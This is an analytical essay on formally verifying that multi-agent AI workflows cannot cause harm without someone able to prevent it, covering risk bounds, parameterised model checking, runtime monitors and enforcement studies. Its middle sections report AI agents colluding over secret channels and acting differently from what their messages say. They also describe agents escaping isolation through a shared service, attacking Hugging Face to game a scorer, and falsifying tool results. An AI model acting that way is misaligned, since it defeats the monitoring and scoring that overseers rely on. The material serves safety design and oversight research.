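In tests on recorded runs of agents that use command lines and other tools, the method flagged every command-line run whose worst-case risk exceeded a 20% limit. A simulation that assumed independence flagged only 60% of them. These results show that the approximation is accurate, but not that it would stop real leaks, because the researchers generated the probabilities at random and used the exact worst-case calculation as the correct answer.

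The bound becomes less useful on long runs. If harm follows when any of ten steps fails, and each fails 10% of the time, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 65% if the failures are independent. The method also assumes that an attacker can't change the error rates, which is hard to justify for a language model that reads invoices written by the attacker.

A designer who finds the worst case too pessimistic can measure how often the reviewers fail together by giving both the same known fakes and counting the ones that get past both. If none do, the formula for clean test records gives an upper limit on the joint failure rate.

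### Giving two agents a private channel

The firm's reviewers could all be wrong at once without communicating. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents can talk privately. Their agents work together to transfer hospital patients, assign software tickets or schedule meetings. They first discuss the task in a shared channel and then choose their actions. Each task has an explicit score for the whole group, so the researchers can calculate what another choice would have scored.

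In the main experiment, two agents had a secret channel in addition to the shared one. One version left their cooperative instructions unchanged, and another told them to maximise their own joint reward. The researchers tested 19 models and compared both versions with a control that had only the shared channel.

They measured collusion in two ways. The first used *regret*, which is how much more an agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair's *coalition advantage* is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's, so it rises when the pair does well compared with the rest. For the second, a language model read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

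| Change from the control | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models (57.89%) | 15 of 19 models (78.95%) |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models (10.53%) | 15 of 19 models (78.95%) |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being told to. I find the count of 11 out of 19 unconvincing because it includes any increase, however small. If the secret channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about 32% of the time. For 15 or more, the figure is about 1%, so the result for agents told to favour the pair is much stronger.

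It is also debatable whether the first group was colluding at all. In one of the paper's example messages, an agent claims a task and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk.

Agents' messages often did not match their actions. Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Across models, the conversation score and the coalition advantage were weakly negatively correlated. A monitor that reads only the messages could therefore miss agents that gain at others' expense and flag agents that discuss collusion without acting on it.

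The damage colluding agents could do depended on the actions available to them. The researchers told some pairs in the hospital task to sabotage the group, even if this also harmed themselves. When one of the pair controlled the shared supplies, the group's normalised regret rose from a normal 0.04 to 0.09 to between 0.16 and 0.3. With other pairs, it reached only 0.07 to 0.2. This fits the game model, in which conspirators can do only what their actions allow. The designer should therefore look most carefully at agents whose actions affect everyone else.

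### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

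The incident contradicts several assumptions that a designer might have made in modelling these agents:

| Assumption | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Agents in separate test environments can't communicate | They communicated through a shared service for installing software |
| Each run is a separate game with one agent | Hundreds of agents worked on common projects |
| Testing an agent alone shows everything it can help to do | Groups reached milestones that their members could not have reached alone |
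| Each agent pursues only its own score | Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others |
| Transcripts show what the agents did | About 7% contained at least one falsified tool result |

The first assumption matters most because the next two depend on it. A designer is safer treating anything that one agent can change and another can read as a channel between them. A designer could easily have overlooked this with the software service and seen it as a channel between one agent and a library of programs.

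The fourth would undermine a prediction based on what each agent stands to gain, but a proof of preclusion doesn't use such a prediction. On the fifth, the falsified results that METR saw were small and easy to notice, but they still matter to anyone who wants to learn a game model from recordings, because the agents had a motive to falsify more.

The agents also had a coordinator. The agent that started the message board passed its work on to a second agent, which sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. The coordinator used messages to do roughly what the virtual supervisor does in Dima and colleagues' logic, so a designer who wants to show that a group can't cause harm can sensibly assume that its members pool their knowledge.

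Most of the activity came from copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share was roughly 5%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators. Running many agents also makes rare behaviour likely. If one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board, then 10,000 independent runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The other agents then only have to find it, and more can join as they start up. The upper bound on each agent's actions therefore has to include whatever any other agent might make available to it.

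The investigation has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not capture all the relevant activity, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The counts may be somewhat off, but the existence of the board alone refutes a model in which the agents are isolated.

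A designer can respond by giving each run its own copy of every service, so that no agent can read what another has written. If that is too expensive, all the runs that share a service belong in one game model, and the designer has to test the agents together as well as alone.

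## Systems that agents join and leave

A designer who wants to put every agent that shares a service into one game model has to know which agents those are, but often nobody does. A firm may add reviewers in a busy month, a supplier may connect its own billing agent, and many language-model agents can start other agents to help them.

In a system of *unknown but constant size*, the designer doesn't know how many agents there will be, but the number stays the same throughout each run. In an *open system*, agents also join and leave while it runs. A proof that covers every constant size may not cover an open system, since a run that starts with five agents and ends with three has no constant size.

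### A safeguard that fails when reviewers join

Suppose the firm replaces R with a panel of n = 2m + 1 reviewers and pays an invoice if more than half of them approve it. Every reviewer can certainly reject. D can't hold or split a request and E can't stop a payment, so the panel is the only safeguard.

If m reviewers reject a fake invoice, the other m + 1 can still approve it. Any m + 1 reviewers can guarantee that the payment is blocked, but no smaller group can. A check limited to coalitions of at most k agents therefore passes only if m + 1 ≤ k, which means that the number of reviewers, n = 2m + 1, is at most 2k − 1.

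| Reviewers | Smallest group that can prevent the payment | Void if groups of up to two count? | Void if groups of up to three count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | No | No |
| 5 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

A panel of three passes a check that admits pairs. When two more reviewers join, the panel fails the same check, even if the newcomers are just as reliable as the others. (One extra reviewer does no harm, because two rejections out of four leave a tie.)

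Arrivals during a vote are worse. Suppose newcomers can vote on a request that is already under review. If all three reviewers reject a fake invoice and four newcomers approve it, the firm pays. A slightly larger group of newcomers can outvote any number of reviewers, so no coalition of the agents already present can guarantee any outcome. Security engineers call this a Sybil attack when one party controls the newcomers. An agent that can start other agents might be able to carry one out alone.

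A payment can also go through because agents leave. If three of five reviewers reject an invoice but two of those three leave before the count, the remaining reviewers favour payment two to one. In the original workflow, R might be the only agent able to prevent the payment. If R leaves, the outcome depends on whether the software waits for R's approval or skips the review.

### Templates and cutoffs

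The designer can't check every possible panel size one by one. *Parameterised verification* covers all sizes at once by using an *agent template*, which describes the states and actions of one kind of agent and what each action leads to. A system of size n consists of n copies of the template and an environment that represents everything else.

Some systems have a *cutoff*, a number of agents beyond which adding more produces no new relevant behaviour. Kouvaros and Lomuscio found cutoffs for several kinds of system in *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* (2013). In one example, trains share a tunnel that has room for only one, and a controller lets them in with a traffic light. The logic can describe what holds on every run and what each train knows. It leaves out "in the next step" because a formula could use that phrase to count the agents, which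 would make the verification problem undecidable.

Their tool does the following:

1. It builds the system with one agent and checks that the environment allows every shared action that the agent is ready to take.
2. It counts the agents that the property mentions. The cutoff is this number or 2, whichever is larger.
3. It checks the property on a system of that size.

If step 1 succeeds, the controller always returns to the same state before it switches from one train to another, so the other trains' moves don't change what the trains named in the property can do. If step 1 fails, the method gives no cutoff.

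The property in the experiment was that a train in the tunnel knows that no other train is there. It mentions two trains, so the cutoff is 2, and the check took under 0.1 seconds. Directly checking a system of 60 trains took about 22 minutes, and checking 80 trains exceeded the one-hour limit.

Some systems have no cutoff. The paper's counterexample works like a firm in which each payment needs a sign-off from another agent, and an agent that has signed off can never act again. The property "the firm makes at most five payments" is true for up to six agents and false for seven. Whatever size the designer stops checking at, a similar property holds up to that size and fails in a larger system.

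*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) instead searches backwards from harmful states, such as "two agents are in the restricted area", to check whether any number of agents could reach them.

Neither method checks what a coalition *can* do, but a designer could still use either one like the LTL tool for neural agents, by fixing R's behaviour and leaving the other agents free. If R is a program that rejects every fake invoice, it becomes part of the environment, and the proof covers any number of other agents. This use is an inference, and the system must still meet the method's conditions.

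### Coalitions in systems of any size

*Parameterised Model Checking for Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) addresses coalitions directly with PATL, a logic that adds variables for agents to ATL. A formula can express, for example, that any two reviewers have a strategy for keeping the money in the account, however many other agents there are. Each agent sees only its own local state, and strategies are uniform and memoryless.

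The general problem is undecidable because these systems can imitate broadcast protocols, in which one process sends a message that all the others receive, and the problem was already known to be undecidable for those protocols. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore restrict the method to systems in which every state is one of two kinds. A *resource state*, such as the tunnel, admits one agent at a time, and that agent must later release it. Any number of agents can enter a *non-resource state* together. The restriction also excludes systems that use up their agents, as the sign-off example does.

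For systems that qualify, a formula holds in a single abstract model exactly when it holds in every system with at least as many agents as the formula names. The model tracks the named agents individually. For the others, it records which states are occupied but not by how many agents. A template with three states therefore needs at most eight such records (2³), however many trains there are.

In the paper's example, priority trains go before normal ones at a tunnel, and the question is whether they can keep all normal trains out forever. According to the paper, one priority train can't do this but two can, because one keeps requesting entry while the other is inside. However, the printed rules let a train repeat its request indefinitely without entering. The controller can't accept a normal train while a priority request is pending, so a single priority train seems to be enough. The paper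 doesn't report running a model checker on the example, which would probably have caught this. With this mistake, a responsibility check would identify a pair as the minimal group when one agent could have acted alone.

This framework can't model a panel that decides by majority, because an agent's next state depends on which actions the others take, not on how many agents take each one. Three approvals and two rejections therefore have the same effect as two approvals and three rejections.

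The method also requires every "for all agents" to come at the front of the formula. The designer can state that every reviewer can preclude the harm from the start, which is enough to prove that there is no void. But the designer can't state that in each later state *some* reviewer can preclude it, and the procedure that marks states one by one requires such statements.

### Joining and leaving during a run

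In *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio allow infinitely many agents to pass through a system. Each agent belongs to one of finitely many types and keeps its information in a small database. The logic describes time and knowledge, and "every agent" means every agent present at the moment the formula is evaluated. In an auction, for example, a formula can state that everyone currently attending will eventually learn the price.

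Model checking is undecidable in general here too, but the paper gives two conditions under which a finite model has the same properties as the infinite system. The total number of agents and data items in any one state must stay below a fixed bound b, and the system's rules must not depend on particular names. The finite model can then reuse the names of agents that have left. A step might replace everything in the old state, so the model needs about 2b names, plus some spare ones for the formula and the actions. For example, 15 names for each type of agent are enough if b is 5, each action has at most one parameter, and the formula has two variables and no fixed names.

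The paper reports no experiments and leaves methods for generating these finite models to later work. Its logic can also mislead designers, because it counts an absent agent as knowing everything. "Before every payment, R knows that the invoice is genuine" would therefore be true if R had left.

*Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by requiring an agent to be present in order to know anything. In its model, agents can join or leave at any time. The number present has no upper limit, but only finitely many can join during any one run. Newcomers start in the template's initial state, and agents that leave can't return. The logic can express what holds on every run and what agents know.

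The problem is again undecidable, because the number of agents in a given state can store a number for a simulated computer. The paper's main idea is to turn an open system into one of constant size. The designer adds two states to the template, "not yet joined" and "gone", along with actions for joining and leaving. If eight agents take part in an open run, even if never all at once, the run matches one with eight permanent copies of the template, some of which spend part of the run in the added states. The designer can then use methods for systems of constant size.

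This method always gives an answer for *collective* systems, where an agent is unaffected by whether others take the same action. It may return no answer for systems where only one kind of action happens at a time. In those systems, an existing cutoff remains valid if newcomers wait for the next action that everyone takes together and then end up in the same state as the rest.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested a collective system of robots on a four-position track. Each robot's sensor could be wrong by one position, and the robots had to stop at position 2 or 3. All three properties they checked held for any number of robots. The model had 1.49 million reachable states and took 30 seconds to build.

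The other test was the train tunnel, where the model had only 45 states. Two trains are never in the tunnel together, but a red light does not always turn green again, because a train can leave the system while it is in the tunnel, and the light then stays red for ever. This may be desirable, since a real train that has lost its connection is still in the tunnel. In the model, a departing agent disappears completely, so the designer has to record in the environment anything it leaves behind, such as a train or a pending request.

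This method doesn't cover coalitions either, and the paper leaves strategies to future work. Adding strategies would raise the question of who controls the leave action, which doesn't matter for a property of *every* run. In a game, if leaving is the agent's own choice, a coalition can plan to stay. If an agent can crash or lose its connection, the proof model has to let that happen at the worst moment, so a coalition needs a plan that still works after losing any member that might crash.

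### Neural and random agents in any number

Language-model agents usually behave with some randomness. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2022), Lomuscio and Pirovano check probabilities in swarms built from several agent templates, where the number of agents is unknown but constant. Their method uses a model that may include runs the swarm can't produce, and it doesn't always reach a verdict. They knew of no cutoffs for probabilistic systems.

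The 2024 work by Kouvaros and colleagues uses a template with neural perception and programmed action lists, as in the aircraft example. Their test case is a guarding game in which every agent in a colony either guards or rests each round. Guarding reduces an agent's health and resting restores it, but if nobody guards, all the resting agents lose health. The network determines whether an agent is fit to guard.

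The properties cover a fixed number of steps. Some are *universal*, meaning that they concern every run, and others are *existential*, meaning that they require only one suitable run. The method tracks the m agents that the property mentions and adds one abstract agent that stands for any number of others. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, explain how it also finds an *emergence threshold*, which is a number of agents from which a property always holds:

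- For a universal property, it checks the abstract system. If the property holds there, m + 1 is a threshold. If not, there is no threshold.
- For an existential property, it finds the smallest real system that can do everything the abstract one can within the given number of steps. If the property holds there, the size of that system is a threshold. If not, there is no threshold.

In the experiments, a colony of at least three agents had a way to survive for three, four or five steps. A colony of any size could also die out. The minimum size needed to survive depends on how much health agents lose and regain. In the paper's small illustration, where guarding uses 1 point of health, resting restores 1 and an unguarded round removes 2, two agents can survive by taking turns guarding and resting.

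The guarding game has no outside opponent, so a run in which the colony survives shows that all its agents could keep it alive by coordinating, but not what a smaller group could guarantee. An emergence threshold also suits properties that need enough agents to hold, but in the majority panel, adding reviewers can make a property false. For example, "some pair can prevent the payment" is true for three reviewers and false for every panel of five or more.

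The table shows which of these features each method has.

| Method | Membership can change during a run | Covers what coalitions can do | Includes neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs (2013) | No | No | No |
| Finite abstractions (2015) | Yes | No | No |
| PATL (2016) | No | Yes | No |
| Joining and leaving (2019) | Yes | No | No |
| Probabilistic swarms (2022) | No | No | No |
| Neural-symbolic templates (2024) | No | No | Yes |

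Akintunde and colleagues' method can check coalitions of agents with neural perception, but only when the number of agents is known. The 2024 extended abstract leaves strategic properties to future work. The more recent *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* doesn't cover coalitions either.

### Newcomers that fit no template

All these methods assume that a newcomer is a copy of a template the designer already has, so they have difficulty with an agent the designer has never seen. A mix of agents from different developers isn't a problem in itself, because several of the methods allow more than one template.

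To prove that a coalition of known agents can preclude a harm, the designer can model each newcomer with a template for an *unknown agent*. The template has a single state and allows any action the interface permits at any time, so it covers everything a real newcomer could do through the interface, whoever built it and whatever it remembers. But the designer can't rely on an unknown agent to prevent anything, because it has no test record. Until new reviewers on a panel have passed the tests, the designer has to assume they might approve fake invoices.

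Tools are harder to handle. Many agents get their tools from separate servers, whose operators can add new ones. Suppose the accounting server adds a refund command that needs no review, and D uses it to send money to a fake supplier. No agent has joined or left, but R can no longer prevent the wrong payment. If D can't hold a request and E can't stop a payment, the new command creates a void among single agents.

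A silent model update is like one agent leaving and another joining, except that the membership list doesn't change. The new model also takes over the old one's permissions and unfinished conversations, whereas newcomers in the 2019 framework start in the initial state. If all five reviewers on a panel use the same model, an update replaces them all at once.

These changes affect the bounds on an agent's actions differently:

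| Change | Upper bound from the interface | Lower bound from tests |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown agent joins through the usual interface | Still valid | Empty until someone tests the agent |
| A tool server adds a command | No longer valid | Needs retesting, because the agent's input now includes the new tool |
| The developer silently updates the model | Still valid | No longer valid |

A proof that R can preclude a harm uses R's lower bound and D's upper bound, so a silent update to R invalidates it but a silent update to D does not. New tools endanger the proof mainly when D gets them.

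### Admission rules

The firm can restore many of the missing assumptions by controlling who joins and when. The rules here are inferences from the conditions behind the proofs:

- **Fix the panel when D submits a request.** Agents that arrive later vote only on later requests, so newcomers can't outvote the reviewers halfway through.
- **Limit the number of voters.** If the check admits groups of at most k agents, the panel can have at most 2k − 1 voters. Other agents can still join to do different work.
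- **Count absent reviewers as not approving.** A payment then needs approval from more than half of the original panel, so a departure can't help a fake invoice through. But genuine invoices may get stuck, much like the trains at the red light.
- **Fix the list of commands.** A gateway between the agents and the tool servers can block any command that isn't in the game model.
- **Treat every change of model, prompt or tools as a departure and an arrival.** The changed agent has to pass the admission tests again before it counts as a safeguard.

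The last rule works only if the firm finds out about changes to the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the firm needs either a fixed version that the developer promises not to alter or continued retesting.

The firm could instead leave the panel's size unlimited and let any two reviewers block a payment. A pair can then always prevent the harm. This rule is also easier to verify, since the 2019 paper by Kouvaros and colleagues notes that its framework could count how many agents take an action, up to a fixed number. That is enough to detect two rejections, but not to compare votes on a panel of unlimited size. However, large panels block many genuine invoices. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of them, a panel of three blocks 2.8% and a panel of eleven blocks 30%.

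The result also depends on who applies the admission rules. Suppose an administrator P can add voters while a three-member panel that decides by majority is reviewing a payment request. Two reviewers can prevent the payment only if P doesn't add enough approvers to outvote them. The smallest group that can guarantee that the payment is prevented is therefore two reviewers and P, so a check limited to pairs finds a void. If a program closes the voter list when D submits the request, and P can't override it, two reviewers are enough.

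## Whether a design-time verdict holds after deployment

Admission rules keep unknown agents and commands out of the payment workflow, but the agents inside it can still change. A no-void proof therefore covers the running system only while its assumptions hold. A proof that relies on R shows that R could have prevented any wrong payment that goes out, provided that R can still reject every request, D and E have no actions outside their upper bounds, and the model has the right transitions and harm labels.

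When a condition fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the proof no longer supports it. Many ordinary changes can have this effect:

| Change after deployment | How it could break the proof |
|---|---|
| New model version | R stops noticing forged letterheads |
| New prompt | The firm tells R to avoid delays, and R starts approving doubtful invoices |
| New tool | D gets a command that edits a supplier's bank details after approval |
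| New channel | D can send R messages that sway its decisions |
| New participant | A supplier's billing agent can release payments without approval |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Invoices arrive in a language that R never saw in its tests |

Unfamiliar inputs are the hardest of these to manage because nobody has changed the system, so the change log has no entry to prompt a new check.

### Checking the model while the system runs

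Engineers who verify cars and aircraft face the same problem, because their proofs apply to equations that model the machines. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) warns that a safety proof carries over to a machine only as far as the model is adequate. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, proposed testing the model's adequacy while the machine runs.

Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the water level x and chooses a flow f in litres per second, where a negative number drains the tank. It chooses again after at most ε seconds. If the tank holds m litres, the offline proof covers every controller that keeps to

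−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

For a 100-litre tank with 95 litres in it and a controller that acts every 10 seconds, the highest safe flow is 0.5 litres per second. The method turns the proof into three monitors:

- The **controller monitor** checks each flow before the valves move. A flow of 0.8 would bring the tank to 103 litres, so a proven fallback action, such as draining, replaces it.
- The **model monitor** compares each measurement with the one before. If the tank held 80 litres and took in 0.5 litres per second for 10 seconds, it should now hold about 85. A reading of 88 means that water is coming from a source the model leaves out.
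- The **prediction monitor** allows for disturbances of a known size. If rain can add 0.1 litres per second, a flow of 0.5 at 95 litres could lead to 101, so the fallback takes over.

A monitor that checked only for an overflow would trigger too late. The prediction monitor works only if the disturbance is bounded. As Mitsch and Platzer point out, no guarantee can cover a system that might deviate infinitely from its model.

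*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies safety rules for self-driving cars, explains how a monitor extends a proof to the real machine. If the starting state meets the proof's assumptions and the monitor accepts the step, the proof also covers the new state. Like the older Simplex design, ModelPlex switches to a safe controller when necessary, but it checks the model of the surroundings as well as the controller. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors don't reveal the full state.

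Mitsch and Platzer say a real system fits the model if it reaches only states that the model can reach, so a controller that always uses half the permitted inflow fits. In the terms used for agents, this checks only an upper bound. That is enough for "the tank never overflows", which concerns every run, but not for a claim about what an agent *could* do. If the drain jams shut, no monitor will detect it until the controller tries to drain the tank.

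### Monitors for language-model agents

Several recent systems apply similar checks to language-model agents. VeriGuard is probably the closest to ModelPlex. According to Dantas and colleagues, it verifies a policy for the agent offline and then uses that policy as a monitor. AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process while the agent works, whereas ProbGuard, the monitor tested on a simulated household agent, uses a Markov chain learned in advance.

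*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) presents a framework that records every message, tool call and memory access in a multi-agent system as a step. Each agent has a *role contract* that lists its obligations, such as citing sources, and the actions it is allowed to take. Any other action is a violation. A program between the agents and their tools can allow, rewrite or block a proposed action.

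The set of allowed actions is an upper bound, so a designer can copy it from the game model. The framework also gives each agent a drift score, the share of its actions that fall outside the set. This score could mislead someone checking for responsibility voids. If D splits one payment in 1,000 actions, its score is only 0.1%, but that one split shows the model was wrong about D.

The framework also includes tests for unfamiliar conditions. One searches for small input changes that cause a violation, within a fixed budget. Another deliberately makes services time out or return old data. Paduraru and colleagues report no experiments, so it is not yet clear how many violations these tests would find.

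A monitor can check only what passes through it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents communicated through a service for installing software, so a monitor that read only their ordinary messages would have missed those exchanges.

### An agent can lose an ability without anyone noticing

One observation is enough to refute an upper bound. If D's upper bound leaves out splitting payments and D then splits one, the bound is wrong. A monitor that checks actions before they take effect can also stop the payment.

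A lower bound can fail unnoticed. Suppose a silent update leaves R unable to reject anything. As long as every invoice is genuine, R approves them all, as it did before. When a fake arrives, R approves that too, and the log records one more approval. The firm learns that something is wrong only when someone recognises the fake, perhaps months later. A fall in R's overall rejection rate would be a clue, but it could also mean that fewer fakes are arriving.

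| Observation | What it shows |
|---|---|
| D splits a payment | D's upper bound must include splitting |
| D submits 10,000 requests and splits none | D rarely splits under these conditions, but it might be able to |
| R approves 10,000 genuine invoices | Nothing about whether R can reject a fake |
| R approves a known fake | R doesn't catch every fake |

The firm therefore has to deliberately test R's ability to refuse. It can plant fake invoices among the real ones and make them payable to its own account, so that it loses no money if R approves one. The fake invoices must look real, since R might otherwise reject them only because it recognises a test. The firm has to test E's ability to stop a payment in the same way.

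The right number of trials depends on how small a loss of ability the firm wants to detect:

| R's true rejection rate | Chance of at least one miss in 5 trials | Chance of at least one miss in 29 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 41% | 95% |
| 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |

Five trials a day would quickly reveal that R had stopped working, but a fall from 99% to 90% could go unnoticed for several days. Even at 99%, R would miss a planted invoice about once every 20 days, so one miss doesn't show that R has changed. The firm should still run a larger batch of trials straight after a miss.

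Trials also leave R unchecked between tests. If one fake arrives in actual use each day and the firm tests R once a week, R could approve about seven fakes before the next test. The admission rules already require new tests after every known change, so the regular trials are meant to catch unannounced changes.

### Making an assumption true

A firm can sometimes enforce an assumption instead of watching for violations. In the bounded payment workflow, R is a program that can certainly reject requests. The check still couldn't prove that R can prevent the wrong payment from the start, because D might split the payment and avoid review.

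Suppose the firm puts a gateway in front of the bank, and the gateway releases money only for requests that R has approved. If D splits a payment, every part now has to go through R. R can reject them all, whatever D and E do, so R can preclude the harm from the start and there is no void among single agents. Four of the eight systems that fitted the original bounds remain, and none of them has a void. The firm still doesn't know whether D can hold requests or E can stop payments, but neither affects the verdict.

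The gateway must be the only program with access to the bank account. It must also check that the amount and payee match the ones R approved. Otherwise, D could get a genuine invoice approved and then change the account number.

A designer can check part of this before deployment. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that examines a workflow's graph of steps in less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. In a test on 18 workflows, 55% failed a policy on human approval. Such a check can show that every path to a payment goes through a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer can recognize a fake invoice.

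Another system, Agent-C, intervenes while the language model writes a tool call and steers it towards one that follows the rules. In tests on retail and airline tasks, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The task score probably rose because Agent-C gave the agent a permitted action instead of a refusal.

### When enforcement removes a safeguard

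Blocking an action helps if only outsiders could have used it to cause harm, but it can create a void if someone needed the action to prevent harm.

Suppose R is a language model that approves every fake, D can't hold a request, and tests have shown that E can certainly stop a payment. E alone can prevent the harm. Suppliers then complain about late payments, and the firm makes the gateway block any command that cancels an approved payment. Now neither E nor anyone else can stop a wrong payment, even though the rule looks harmless because it only restricts what agents can do.

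*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. The study used language models as *verifiers* that approve or reject each action before it takes effect. The verifiers often confused tools that check a customer's identity, which the rules allow, with tools that change the customer's data. When a verifier blocks the identity check, the agent loses the step it needs to act safely.

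The game model should include the enforcement mechanism. If the mechanism is a program that nobody can change during a run, the designer can build its behaviour into the model's transitions. If it is a language model, it is another agent with its own lower and upper bounds, and the designer has to test whether it blocks what it should. Sah and colleagues used the same model for the agent and the verifier, so both might make the same mistakes.

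Their setup also had a rule that would make a proof of preclusion impossible. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the system accepted the last one so that the task could continue. This happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs with a verifier, so it matters little for an average. In a game model, though, an agent could get any action through by proposing it three times, so the verifier could delay a wrong payment but could not guarantee blocking it.

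The opposite problem arises when a gateway counts as an agent and can certainly block every command. It can then preclude every harm that requires a command, so the check will never find a void for those harms. That result is correct but useless to a firm that wants a person or team to answer for mistakes. The firm could leave the gateway out of the admitted coalitions and include the administrator who sets its rules, as long as the administrator can change those rules in time.

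### What blocking achieved in one benchmark

Sah and colleagues studied how blocking affects whole tasks using τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow written rules. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model worked without a verifier, with a general verifier, and with a verifier that also had the rules in its prompt. They ran each task three times in each setup, for a total of 2,970 runs.

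They counted a success as *safe* if the agent reached the customer's goal without breaking a rule, and as *unsafe* if it broke at least one.

| Model and domain | Safe successes, no verifier | Safe successes, verifier with rules | Unsafe successes, no verifier | Unsafe successes, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
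| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The study's best-known result is that verifiers intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions while safe successes stayed below 5% in most settings. But safe success was about as rare without a verifier, and it was no lower with the rule-based verifier in any setting. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, though Dantas and colleagues list the result under that claim and call it the field's most consequential finding from a single study.

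The 94% is also hard to interpret. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B in retail, where the rate of unsafe success barely changed. The three-rejection rule took effect too rarely to explain this. The verifier and the script that later labelled the violations may have checked for different things.

Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success to agents that look for another unsafe route after being blocked. But in the detailed example from Sah and colleagues, the agent had no verifier, so it was not reacting to a block. When a customer refused to give personal details, the agent entered "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted them.

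Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session. This is a sensible upper bound for a program to enforce. The gate would have to cover the name and postcode too, because once the lookup succeeds, the customer number it returns is a genuine tool result, so the gate would accept it.

The verifiers' clearest drawback was the extra computing, as runs with one used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as runs without. For the payment workflow, the study is a reason to measure how many wrong payments go out and how many genuine ones get paid, since a verifier may block many actions without changing either number.

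### Rechecking only what changed

Rerunning the whole check after every update would take a lot of computation. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* can reduce the work by checking each agent against a short description of its surroundings. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2022) applies this method to what agents can bring about with uniform, memoryless strategies.

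To prove that a coalition can achieve several goals at once, one for each member, the designer does the following:

1. For each member i, write an assumption Aᵢ about how the rest of the system can affect it. The assumption may allow more behaviour than the real system has, but not less.
2. Show that member i can achieve its own goal in a small model that contains only i and Aᵢ.
3. Show that the real surroundings of i satisfy Aᵢ. It is often enough to look at the parts of the system that interact with i directly or through a few steps.

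A strategy that works against surroundings with extra freedom also works in the real system, so the coalition can achieve all the goals together.

Mikulski and colleagues tested this on an election with a coercer, checking whether one voter can make sure she is never punished unless she votes for candidate 1. With four voters, the full model had about 279,000 states and took 30 seconds to check, while the small model had 7,889 states and took half a second. With five voters, checking the full model exceeded the two-hour limit. Checking the small model still produced an answer with six voters, in 135 seconds, but not with seven.

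They use the method to save time on a single check, but it also separates the parts of a proof that an update can affect. In the payment workflow with a gateway, the assumption for R is "no money leaves unless R has approved the request". What the designer has to recheck then depends on what changed:

| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| The developer updates D or E | Nothing, if the gateway still controls every payment |
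| The developer updates R | R's ability to reject |
| The firm changes the gateway | Whether money can leave without R's approval |
| Someone opens a second route to the bank | The same |

This saving is an inference from the rule. The rule combines goals that each member can achieve alone. Neither of two agents can guarantee that their backups will match, so the rule can't show that they can restore matching backups together. The rule also proves only that agents can do something, not that they can't. If the small model gives no strategy, the assumption may have been too loose, so proving that there is a void still requires the refutation model.

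### How much evidence there is

For their survey, Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. They rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine. Seven claims got the lowest rating, "very low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The other two got "moderate", including the claim that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 cases.

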